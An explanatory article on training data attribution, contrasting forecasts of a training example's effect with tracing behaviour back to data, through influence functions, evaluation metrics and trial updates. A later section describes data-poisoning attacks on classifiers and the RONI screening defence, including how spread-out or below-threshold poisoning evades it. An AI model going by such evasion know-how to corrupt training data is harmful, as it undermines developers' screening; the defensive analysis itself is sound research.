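# Predicting a Training Example's Effect Before Training, and Tracing Behaviour to Data Afterwards

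## What separates forecasting an example's effect from tracing a behaviour back to its data?

Data attribution is the study of how particular training examples shape a model's behaviour. Much of this work is retrospective attribution, in which a researcher takes an output from a trained model and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. Developers can also use the same tools for prospective screening, which means estimating a candidate example's effect before the model trains on it, in order to accept the example, reject it or change its weight.

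An operator might update a chat assistant every night on that day's conversations with users. One Monday, those conversations include a long exchange in which a user argues fluently but wrongly that two common medicines are safe to take together. Before the update runs, the operator asks what this conversation would do to the assistant. A week later, the assistant gives another user the same bad advice, and the operator asks which conversation caused it. Much of the same mathematics applies to both questions, but the operator asks them from quite different positions, and most of the difficulty of forecasting comes from that difference.

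### Training, and a function from data to behaviour

The assistant is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. For each example, the training code computes a loss, a number that is higher the further the model's output is from the example's text. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving all the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that example. Each such move is called an update, and the learning rate sets how far it goes. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

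Training code usually works through the data in small batches. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, write the plainest version of the update like this:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) × (sum of the loss gradients at θ(t) over the batch)

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters after t updates and η(t) for the learning rate. A night's training repeats this update many times, starting from the previous night's checkpoint. Each gradient depends on parameters that earlier batches have changed, so the order of the conversations matters.

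Finding an example's effect means comparing two training runs that differ only in that example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) sets up this comparison by giving each of n possible training examples a weight. A weight of 0 leaves the example out, 1 includes it as usual, and 2 doubles its loss during training. A learning algorithm turns the list of weights, w, into a trained model, and a measurement turns that model into a single number. Together, these two steps define a function f(w) from data weights to a model output. The operator would take the measurement on a probe set, a fixed collection of test prompts that should include a few about those two medicines.

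Let w be a list of weights that gives the disputed conversation a 0 and all the other Monday conversations a 1, and let w⁺ be the same list with the disputed conversation's weight raised to 1. Adding the conversation changes the output by f(w⁺) − f(w), and removing it changes the output by f(w) − f(w⁺), which is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Reweighting concerns the slope of f, the rate at which the output changes as one weight moves slightly from its current value. An influence function estimates that slope, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) assumes an infinitesimally small change in an example's weight.

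Extrapolating from a slope can misjudge the effect of adding or removing an example, even in a model with one parameter. Suppose training sets that parameter to the weighted average of the examples. Three examples have the value 1 and the candidate has the value 5, all with weight 1 when included. The parameter is 1 without the candidate and 2 with it, so the true effect is exactly 1 in either direction. The slope of the parameter with respect to the candidate's weight is 4/3 when that weight is 0 and 3/4 when it is 1. Extrapolating from the model without the candidate therefore forecasts a rise of 1.33, while extrapolating backward from the model with it forecasts a fall of 0.75. Both estimates get the direction right, but the first is too large and the second too small because the slope decreases as the candidate's weight increases. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty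 and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing a whole data mixture are distinct counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another.

### What the operator knows, and when

A counterfactual is the model that would have resulted from different training data. On Monday evening, the operator has only Sunday's checkpoint, and neither of the two models being compared exists yet. A week later, the assistant trained on the conversation is answering users, and only the model trained without it is counterfactual.

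| | Monday, before the update | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | Does not exist yet | Exists and is open to measurement |
| Training log | Blank for the coming run | Batches, learning rates and checkpoints, perhaps gradients |
| Behaviour | A worry, turned into a probe set | An observed answer |
| Random seed and data order | Undecided, unless the operator fixes them early | Known, if the log holds them |
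| Later data | Unwritten | Known |
| What the answer allows | Reject, reweight or hold the conversation for review | Explain the answer, retrain without the conversation, change the filter |

The log can also include information about each example's gradient. Most attribution tools recompute these gradients in a separate pass over the training set afterwards, but *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) keeps a compressed sketch of them as training produces them. This added 2.6% to training time when fine-tuning small adapter layers on a model with a billion parameters, and 11.3% on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The operator can therefore collect this information with fairly little extra training time, but only for conversations the model has trained on.

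Tracing starts from an answer that somebody has seen, whereas a forecast starts from a guess about what might go wrong. If training damages a model's answers about medicines, a forecast will miss this when its probe set has no prompts about medicines, however good the method. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the forecasting problem broadly, as predicting whether training on a dataset would induce unintended behaviours, without running the training.

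An example can also change the data collected after it. After the Monday update, users talk to a slightly changed assistant, and those conversations become Tuesday's training data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates replay, which holds the later data fixed, from recollection, in which the changed model collects new data. Rege argues that a question about an example's effect has no definite meaning until we specify the unit, the future and the target. For the assistant, the unit might be this conversation's appearance in Monday's run, rather than its text wherever it occurs. The future might be replay or recollection, and the target might be Tuesday's checkpoint or the assistant a week later.

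Tracing a behaviour back to its data is still hard. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Even a correct trace has limited use for forecasting. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, while data that has contributed nothing so far may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. If training on Monday's conversation did cause the bad advice, training on a second copy next Monday could easily have less effect.

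### What "predictive" usually means

"Predictive data attribution" usually means predicting the outcome of retraining without doing the retraining, rather than forecasting an example's effect before training. *Data Attribution at Scale*, a 2024 ICML tutorial, treats it as a version of a classical statistical problem that it calls "weighted refitting". Ilyas and Engstrom define a predictive attribution as an explicit function that approximates f(w) and is quick to evaluate. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses the term in the same way.

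In the usual tests, the retraining uses a subset of a pool that the method has already seen. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) ask what would happen after training on a given subset of one's own training set. A datamodel, a simple function fitted to predict a model's output from which pool examples it trained on, is tested the same way. *Datamodels* (2022) reports a near-perfect match between such predictions and the average output of 100 models trained on each held-out subset. These subsets were new to the datamodel, but it had been fitted using other subsets of the same examples. The very high scores that Ilyas and Engstrom obtained with MAGIC likewise come from dropping random parts of a training set after they had differentiated through the full training run.

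The operator can include an unseen conversation in the notation by putting it in the pool at weight 0, but has no record of the model's response to it. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar examples is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar examples, and readers need to know which of the two a reported accuracy figure covers.

### The part of the error that nobody can remove

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the code shuffles the data and, in a run from scratch, also draws the starting parameters at random. A seed is the number that determines those draws. Write g(w) for a forecast of f(w). Ilyas and Engstrom split its expected squared error, taken over the randomness of training, into two terms:

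mean of (g(w) − f(w))² = (g(w) − mean of f(w))² + variance of f(w)

A better method can shrink the reducible error, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome. The variance does not depend on g, so no method can reduce it. Suppose Monday's data would produce an assistant that gives the bad advice 2% of the time under one shuffle and 10% under another, with both equally likely. A forecaster who does not know the seed minimises expected squared error by predicting the average, 6%, which will be four points off under either shuffle.

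For a single example, this variance is often larger than the effect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, retrained small image classifiers many times with and without individual training images and tested whether each image's effect stood out from the noise. A high p-value means that the measured effect could easily be chance. With 150 images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.331 when the starting parameters varied and 0.025 when only the composition of the batches did. With 500 colour photographs, the figures were 0.692 and 0.487. The nightly assistant faces the less noisy case, since each run starts from a known checkpoint and only the shuffle is unknown. The photograph results suggest that the shuffle alone can still hide one example's effect, although the models and datasets were tiny.

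An operator who controls the training code can fix the seed, the data order and every other random choice before forecasting. Ilyas and Engstrom do this for attribution. Each w then gives a single value of f(w), so the irreducible term is zero. However, the forecast applies only to that run, so it no longer holds if the operator restarts the job with a different shuffle. Fixing the seed also doesn't help predict what users will write later.

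A forecast of the average effect can also miss what the operator most wants to know, which is how much the outcome varies between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the whole spread of outcomes depends on the data. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the uncertainty. Similarly, training the assistant on a particular conversation might leave the expected rate of bad advice at 6%, but change the outcome from a reliable 6% to 1% in nine runs out of ten and 51% in the tenth.

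### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

Scoring a forecast requires a true effect to compare it with. The oldest candidate is leave-one-out, the difference in results between training on everything and training without one example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the requirement as n + 1 training runs to measure this for all n examples. A night with 10,000 conversations would therefore need 10,001 runs, and more if runs were repeated to average out the noise.

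Trajectory-specific leave-one-out measures a narrower effect. Wang and colleagues define it by taking a particular run and redoing the step whose batch contained the example, without that example's gradient. Every later step uses the same batches as before. The effect is the final loss of the altered run minus the final loss of the original. Shuffling adds no noise because the seed and the order stay fixed. The effect is also specific to the step, so two identical conversations can have different effects if they appear at different points in the run. An ordinary influence function has to give them the same score because it uses only the final model.

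Single examples still tend to have tiny effects, so many researchers have moved to groups. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions, reports that removing one record barely changes the final behaviour, while results vary substantially between retraining runs. The standard group measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in this form. The evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and retrains the model on each. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over test examples. Spearman correlation compares only rankings. It is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order, around 0 when the orders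 are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Park and colleagues estimate that computing the LDS requires training 100 to 500 models.

Seed noise pulls this score down even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the loss for Pearson correlation, the version that uses the values themselves in place of their ranks:

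observed correlation = noise-free correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset, and λ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. Estimates of λ were 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.19 for the text classifier BERT. With one run per subset, a perfect forecast of each subset's average result would correlate at about 0.48 with the image classifier's results, 0.85 with GPT-2's and 0.92 with BERT's. Five runs per subset would raise the image classifier's figure to about 0.77. With one run per subset, a correlation of 0.45 may therefore be close to the best possible for the image classifier but poor for BERT, so a correlation is hard to interpret when the noise isn't reported.

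*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out another limitation of the LDS, which is that it assesses sums of individual scores, and quite different patterns of joint effect can share the same individual scores. For example, one conversation might supply the false claim about the medicines and another might teach the assistant to drop its usual warning. Neither would do much harm alone, though the two together could. A method that only adds up one score per conversation cannot represent their combined effect.

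Retraining large models hundreds of times is impractical, so evaluators test retrieval instead. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, provides a synthetic set of facts and measures how well scores recover the documents that logically entail each one. Its recall@k is the share of those documents that appear among the k highest-scoring ones. This test takes less compute than repeated retraining, but it measures relevance, and the results of Sindlinger and colleagues are a reason not to equate relevance with effect.

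Precision and recall suit the operator's nightly decision better. Suppose 20 of 10,000 conversations would do real harm, and a screening method flags 50, of which 15 are harmful. Its precision is 30%, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, and its recall is 75%, the share of harmful conversations it flagged. Accuracy would be useless here, since a method that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time.

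### Right order, wrong size

R-squared is the common measure that does register size. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's squared errors to the squared errors of always guessing the mean, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast worse than the mean scores below 0. Say three conversations would raise the rate of bad advice by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and the forecast says 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, and so is the Pearson correlation. R-squared is about −2.6. (Some papers use "R-squared" for the square of the Pearson correlation, which would be 1 here and would hide the problem completely.)

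Influence estimates can rank groups of examples accurately even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of examples from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They removed each group, retrained a simple classifier and compared the true change with the influence estimate. Spearman correlations ran from 0.89 to 0.99, even where the absolute and relative errors were large, and the estimates were mostly too small. The one-parameter average shows how this can happen: the slope at full weight predicted a change of 0.75 where the real change was 1, because each remaining example counts for more as others are removed. If every estimate is too small by a similar factor, the ranking stays the same. Koh and colleagues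 show that this isn't guaranteed, and they construct cases where it fails. The errors can be much larger for neural networks. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted the predictions of two established methods against true losses, the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph.

A ranking is enough for the operator to decide which fifty of tonight's conversations a reviewer should read first. To apply a rule such as "hold back anything that adds more than one point to the rate of bad advice", the operator needs to know the size of each conversation's effect, because the worst conversation in the ranking could add a tenth of a point or ten points.

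## Does an influence score work for an example the model has not trained on?

On Monday evening, the operator could try the influence function, one of the oldest tools available. It requires a trained model and the gradient of the disputed conversation. The operator can use Sunday's checkpoint as the model and compute the gradient without training on the conversation. In a simple model that has finished training, the influence function forecasts an example's effect about as accurately as it traces one afterwards. Neural networks violate several of the assumptions behind that result, so researchers have had to work out what the score measures in those networks.

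### One formula with two signs

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* adapted the derivation from classical statistics. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that make J(θ), the average loss over n examples, as small as possible. Now add an example z to the objective with a small weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). As ε grows the minimum moves, but the total gradient at the minimum is always zero:

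∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the parameters move further where the loss is flat, because moving there costs the other examples little. If m(θ) is the operator's measurement on the probe set, the chain rule then gives:

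change in m ≈ −ε ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The derivation doesn't require z to be one of the n training examples. Each of those examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n, and adding a new one with the same weight means setting ε to +1/n. A forecast and a trace therefore use the same formula with opposite signs, but the gradients and Hessian come from the model trained without z for a forecast and from the model trained with z for a trace.

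Suppose a one-parameter model has a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each reading z. Training on 99 readings with a mean of 10 sets θ to that mean, and H is 1. A new reading of 110 has a gradient of 10 − 110 = −100, so the formula forecasts that adding it will change θ by 100/99, or +1.01. The mean of all 100 readings is 11, so the exact change is +1.00. After the model has trained on all 100, the same reading has a gradient of 11 − 110 = −99 and a weight of 1/100, so the formula estimates that removing it would change θ by −0.99. The exact change is −1.00.

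Both errors arise because the reading adds curvature, which the formula omits as negligible. If we include it, the curvature in the forecast becomes 1 + 1/99 and the answer is exactly 1.00.

The omission can matter a great deal for unusual examples. In least-squares models, an example's leverage, h, is how far the model's prediction for that example moves when its label moves by one unit. The forecast equals the true effect divided by 1 − h, and the removal estimate equals the true effect multiplied by 1 − h. One reading among a hundred has a leverage of 0.01, so the forecast is about 1.01 times the true effect and the removal estimate is 0.99 times. With a leverage of 0.9, the forecast is ten times too large and the removal estimate ten times too small. The disputed conversation could have a leverage close to 0.9 if hardly anything else in the training data mentions the two medicines together.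 If no other example constrains the model in that direction, the curvature there is zero and the forecast is infinite.

Computing the score directly is out of the question for a large model, since a model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* avoids building the matrix by approximating the vector H⁻¹∇m through repeated products of the Hessian with a vector. That vector depends on the probe set and the current model, but not on the candidate. The operator could compute it once on Monday evening, then score each of 10,000 conversations with one gradient and one dot product. (Leaving out H altogether gives a plain product of two gradients, which approximates the effect of a single training step.)

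The same paper tested removal estimates on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, the estimates closely matched retraining for the 500 most influential images. It also tested a neural network that was still improving when training stopped. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the estimated and true changes was 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network was very small, with 2,616 parameters.

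### What happened in larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested which other networks the method works for. They began with a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. They measured the true effects by removing one example at a time and continuing training from the original solution. The Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

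On the full set of handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation for one mid-sized network was 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without. Accuracy also depended on which training examples Basu and colleagues ranked. In the small digits network trained with weight decay, estimates were good for the 100 most influential images and much worse for images with low scores. The estimates could still be adequate for an operator who acts only on extreme scores.

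Their largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images. The true effects were themselves unreliable in this test, because two more passes through the whole dataset, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change like that can easily hide the effect of one photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined these experiments, along with the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

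Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between the influence formula and retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining from scratch can reach a different solution, whereas the formula describes movement away from the current one. The second comes from damping, a constant that analysts add to the Hessian to make it invertible, which also holds the parameters near their current values. The third comes from stopping training early, because retraining then moves the model further along whether or not anyone removes an example. The last two come from the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate inverse, and were much smaller than the other three across image, regression and language tasks.

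Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that the score does answer, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With the sign set for adding an example, it is the model that minimises:

average departure from the current predictions + ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the current parameters

Here λ is the damping constant. They compared the influence estimates with three different versions of the truth on handwritten digits, and obtained these Pearson correlations:

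| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 random examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast between the last column and the others is clear. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. This is useful for finding mislabelled examples, which the PBRF can also identify. It is less useful to the operator, whose nightly update most resembles retraining from the current parameters. The PBRF describes a model that fits the disputed conversation a little better while changing as little else as possible, whereas a night of training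 on thousands of other conversations changes the model in many other ways.

### Choosing the curvature

The analyst chooses the size of the damping, and this choice affects the ranking. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. Adding a damping of 0.01 shrinks the estimated movement by about 1% in the first direction and divides it by 101 in the second. Changing the damping can therefore reverse the ranking of two conversations that push the model in different directions.

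A small damping constant does not always make the formula usable. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about −5 in one direction of an image classifier. Negative curvature means the loss bends downwards there, so the model is not at a minimum. Damping would have to exceed 5 to cancel it, which is far larger than most of the Hessian's curvatures, as these lie close to zero. The usual remedy, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains in an appendix, is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative for standard losses, and then add damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) does the same for language models and treats the resulting scores as approximations to the PBRF.

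Even that matrix is far too large to invert for a language model, so practical methods approximate it again. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of handling curvature on grammatical patterns and facts. K-FAC, which factors each layer's curvature into smaller matrices, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Ignoring curvature consistently did worst.

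A better approximation improves the score but doesn't make it reliable. At best, 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target pattern, and for facts the figure was never above 35%. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", all ten of the sentences ranked highest by a keyword-search formula contained the pattern, compared with 30% for the best influence method. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescaled every gradient to the same length to stop a few very large ones from dominating, so the operator can use the scores to rank examples but not to tell how large each one's effect would be.

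### How quickly a score expires

Schioppa and colleagues examined five questionable assumptions and could work around four of them. For example, the loss does not need to have a single minimum. They proved that if the Hessian is invertible, there is a point near the current parameters where the reweighted loss also has zero gradient, and the formula approximately locates it. Training may not end at that point, but a method can address this by following the training steps.

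They could not repair the assumption that a small change in an example's weight continues to have a small effect. Two runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ slightly in one example's weight will drift apart, and each further step can widen the gap. If the gap grew by 1% per step, it would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. Straight-line extrapolation fails well before the gap is that large. When Schioppa and colleagues continued training with extra weight on 16 training examples, the distance between the parameters trained with and without the extra weight grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly.

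They next tested whether scores computed at a checkpoint could predict what happened in later training. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to the operator's problem. They picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and computed the influence of each training example on each test example. Then they continued training 32 times, lowering the weight of a different training example each time, and recorded the losses on the test examples at every step. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples, and kept the batch order and other random choices fixed, so shuffling cannot explain the results.

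When Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and hovered around zero. For the image classifier, it was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that an influence score predicts the result of a limited number of further training steps, and that testing it against full retraining is a mistake. The number of steps will depend on the model and the learning rate, so the operator would have to measure it for the assistant.

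The nightly schedule adds another difficulty. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the formula treats the final parameters as optimal for all the training data at once. The assistant trains on a new dataset every night, so it may have partly forgotten the earlier ones. Differentiating through the training steps avoids the optimality assumption but takes more compute.

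### Scores computed before training

Most of this evidence comes from models that had already trained on the examples being scored. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested models that had not. They used TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues that compresses each example's gradient and uses the compressed gradients of the whole pool in place of the Hessian. TRAK therefore needs all the candidates at once, but it can run on a model that has trained on none of them.

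Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia and computed influence scores from the model before and after fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50 random subsets of the passages and calculated the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The LDS was 0.182 for the scores computed before fine-tuning and 0.161 for those computed after.

Part of the difference may be noise, since scores from a fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 0.169 in another experiment in the same paper, so this result doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint is better. Waiting until after training would not have improved the forecasts here, but all of these figures are low. Perfect forecasts could have reached about 0.85 if the training noise resembled what Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2.

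Zhang and colleagues compared each set of scores with retraining but did not compare the two sets with each other, so how closely they match is unknown. Two rankings that each correlate with a third at less than 0.2 could be almost identical or almost opposite. The best indirect evidence is that fine-tuning on the top 60% of passages gave a similar loss with either set of scores, and a lower loss than fine-tuning on a random 60%.

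TRAK scores computed from untrained networks, with random parameters, predicted the results of retraining better than chance and helped to find labels that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately flipped. The classical influence function also beat chance, but by less. The networks were small image classifiers, and the result probably reflects how similar two images are as inputs to the network. I expect this kind of similarity to be a poor guide to whether a fluent argument about medicines changes an assistant's advice.

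### Past contribution and future value

Matlin and colleagues argue that even with perfect influence scores for every past conversation, an operator should not choose new data by its resemblance to the highest scorers, because the value of data depends on the checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains. Their position paper reports no new experiments, but simple models can show both of the problems they describe.

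Redundancy between examples can make an influence score out of date. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If training on an example lowers that probability from 90% to 1%, the gradient for a second copy is 90 times smaller. An influence score computed from the newer checkpoint reflects this change, but one computed before the update does not.

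The other problem is missing prerequisites, which are harder to detect from the current checkpoint. For example, a model might output a × b, where the right answer is 1 and both parameters start at 0. A candidate that changes only b has no effect on the output while a is 0, so its influence score is zero. Once other data has raised a to 1, the same candidate can correct the output by raising b to 1. Similarly, a conversation about drug dosages might do nothing for an assistant that cannot yet do the arithmetic, but become useful once it can. Discarding the conversation after one early screening would be a mistake, and a more accurate Hessian would not prevent it.

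Matlin and colleagues therefore separate five questions about data, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Question | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Whether similar data will be useful later |
| What might explain the contribution? | Whether the model really depends on the data in that way |
| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | Whether predicting attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
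| Does the candidate change help? | Whether the reason for making it was right, and whether it would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | Which data to choose in future |

An influence score for a past conversation is evidence about which data contributed to a model's behaviour, but the operator wants to know whether adding a new conversation would help or harm. To answer that, Matlin and colleagues ask for a comparison that isolates the change and measures both its intended effect and its side effects. The smallest such comparison takes one training step on a copy of Sunday's checkpoint.

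## What does a single trial update reveal?

A trial update is a training step that the operator takes on a copy of the model, measures, and then keeps or discards. It puts the disputed conversation through the real training code, so it needs no assumptions about curvature or about whether the model has finished training. On Monday evening, the operator would proceed like this:

1. Make two copies of Sunday's checkpoint, including the optimizer state. The optimizer is the part of the training code that turns gradients into updates, and its state is the information it carries over from earlier steps.
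2. Train one copy for one step on a batch that contains the disputed conversation.
3. Train the other copy, the control, on the same batch without that conversation, using the same learning rate and random choices.
4. Measure both copies on the probe set and subtract the control's result.
5. Keep the copy trained on the conversation if the difference is acceptable. Otherwise, discard it and continue from the control.

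The control is necessary because a training step changes the assistant whatever the batch contains. If the loss on the medicine prompts rises by 0.05 in the copy trained on the conversation and by 0.04 in the control, the conversation accounts for only 0.01. Many training programs average the loss over the batch, so dropping one of 32 conversations also raises the weight of each of the others from 1/32 to 1/31. The operator can avoid this by dividing the summed loss by 32 in both copies.

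### Reject on Negative Impact

This kind of test predates today's language models. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues applied it to SpamBayes, a filter that learns by counting words in emails labelled as spam or legitimate (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). They were concerned about "dictionary attacks", in which spam full of ordinary words teaches the filter to treat those words as signs of spam.

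The Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) defence tests each email before a spam filter trains on it. RONI draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails from the existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It does this five times with fresh draws and rejects the email if adding it increases the average number of mistakes by enough.

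In a preliminary test on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven kinds of dictionary attack, RONI caught every attack email and flagged none of the ordinary spam. Adding an attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. The most harmful ordinary spam email added 4.4 such errors, so any threshold between the two figures would have separated the two groups.

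RONI succeeds partly because its training sets are small. One email among 21 changes a filter far more than one among 10,000, so its effect is easier to detect. But the measured harm is also much larger than the harm the email would do to the real filter, so RONI is better at identifying harmful emails than at predicting how much harm they would do.

RONI also retrains from scratch each time, which takes little computation for a filter that counts words but a lot for a neural network. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) object that 1,000 examples require 1,000 model fits. They add that the method can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features.

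RONI failed completely against "focused" attacks, which try to make the filter block one particular future email. Nelson and colleagues explain that the defender doesn't yet have the targeted email, so the damage may not appear in the validation results. An operator whose probe set doesn't mention the two medicines has the same problem.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduces a targeted version that counts mistakes on one known target item. For each training example, the method draws several small subsets of the training data, chosen so that classifiers trained on them label the target correctly. It then adds the example to each subset, retrains, and rejects the example if the share of classifiers that mislabel the target exceeds a threshold. The method repeats this with lower and lower thresholds, because subtler harm is easier to detect once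 the worst examples are gone.

They tested both versions on classifiers that an attacker had trained to misjudge particular targets:

| Classifier | Attacks fixed by RONI | Attacks fixed by targeted RONI | Performance after targeted RONI, relative to the clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Software exploits | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Data breaches | Timed out | 20% | 96% |

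The malware results cover only the 97 attacks for which RONI finished in time. Suciu and colleagues could not run either version on an image classifier because each threshold would have required training more than 50,000 networks. The targeted version starts from a mistake that somebody has already seen. To screen examples with it before training, the operator would have to guess the target, such as a question about the two medicines.

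Both versions missed most of the harmful examples because each example had little effect alone and the harm came from many of them together. For instance, a rule that rejects any conversation adding more than one point to the rate of bad advice would accept ten conversations that each add 0.2 points, even though together they might add two. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful examples but also rejects more harmless data, and an adversary who knows the threshold can keep each example's effect below it.

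### Replacing the update with a dot product

Running a separate trial for each of 10,000 conversations, with a probe set of 200 prompts, would require two million measurements, plus the controls. A simple approximation avoids nearly all of them.

Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on the candidate and g(p) the gradient of the average loss on the probe set, both at the current parameters. A plain gradient step on the candidate moves the parameters by −η g(z), where η is the learning rate. Over a short distance, the change in the probe loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement:

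change in probe loss ≈ −η × (g(p) · g(z))

The dot product of the two gradients multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. Training on the candidate lowers the probe loss if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposing directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the candidate's gradient is (3, −1), the probe gradient is (−2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. The update moves the parameters by (−0.03, +0.01). The change in the first parameter raises the probe loss by 0.06 and the change in the second raises it by 0.01, so the predicted rise is 0.07.

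The approximation ignores curvature, which matters more as the step gets longer. Suppose the probe loss has a curvature of 10 in both directions. At a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts a rise of 0.07, and the true rise is 0.075. At a learning rate of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 0.7, but the true rise is 1.2.

As with the influence function, the operator needs to compute the part that depends on the probe set only once. The operator can also run trials for only some candidates and train a small model to predict the results for the rest, as the MATES method does.

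### How Adam changes the forecast

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of its squared gradients. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Parameters with a history of large gradients therefore move less for a given gradient.

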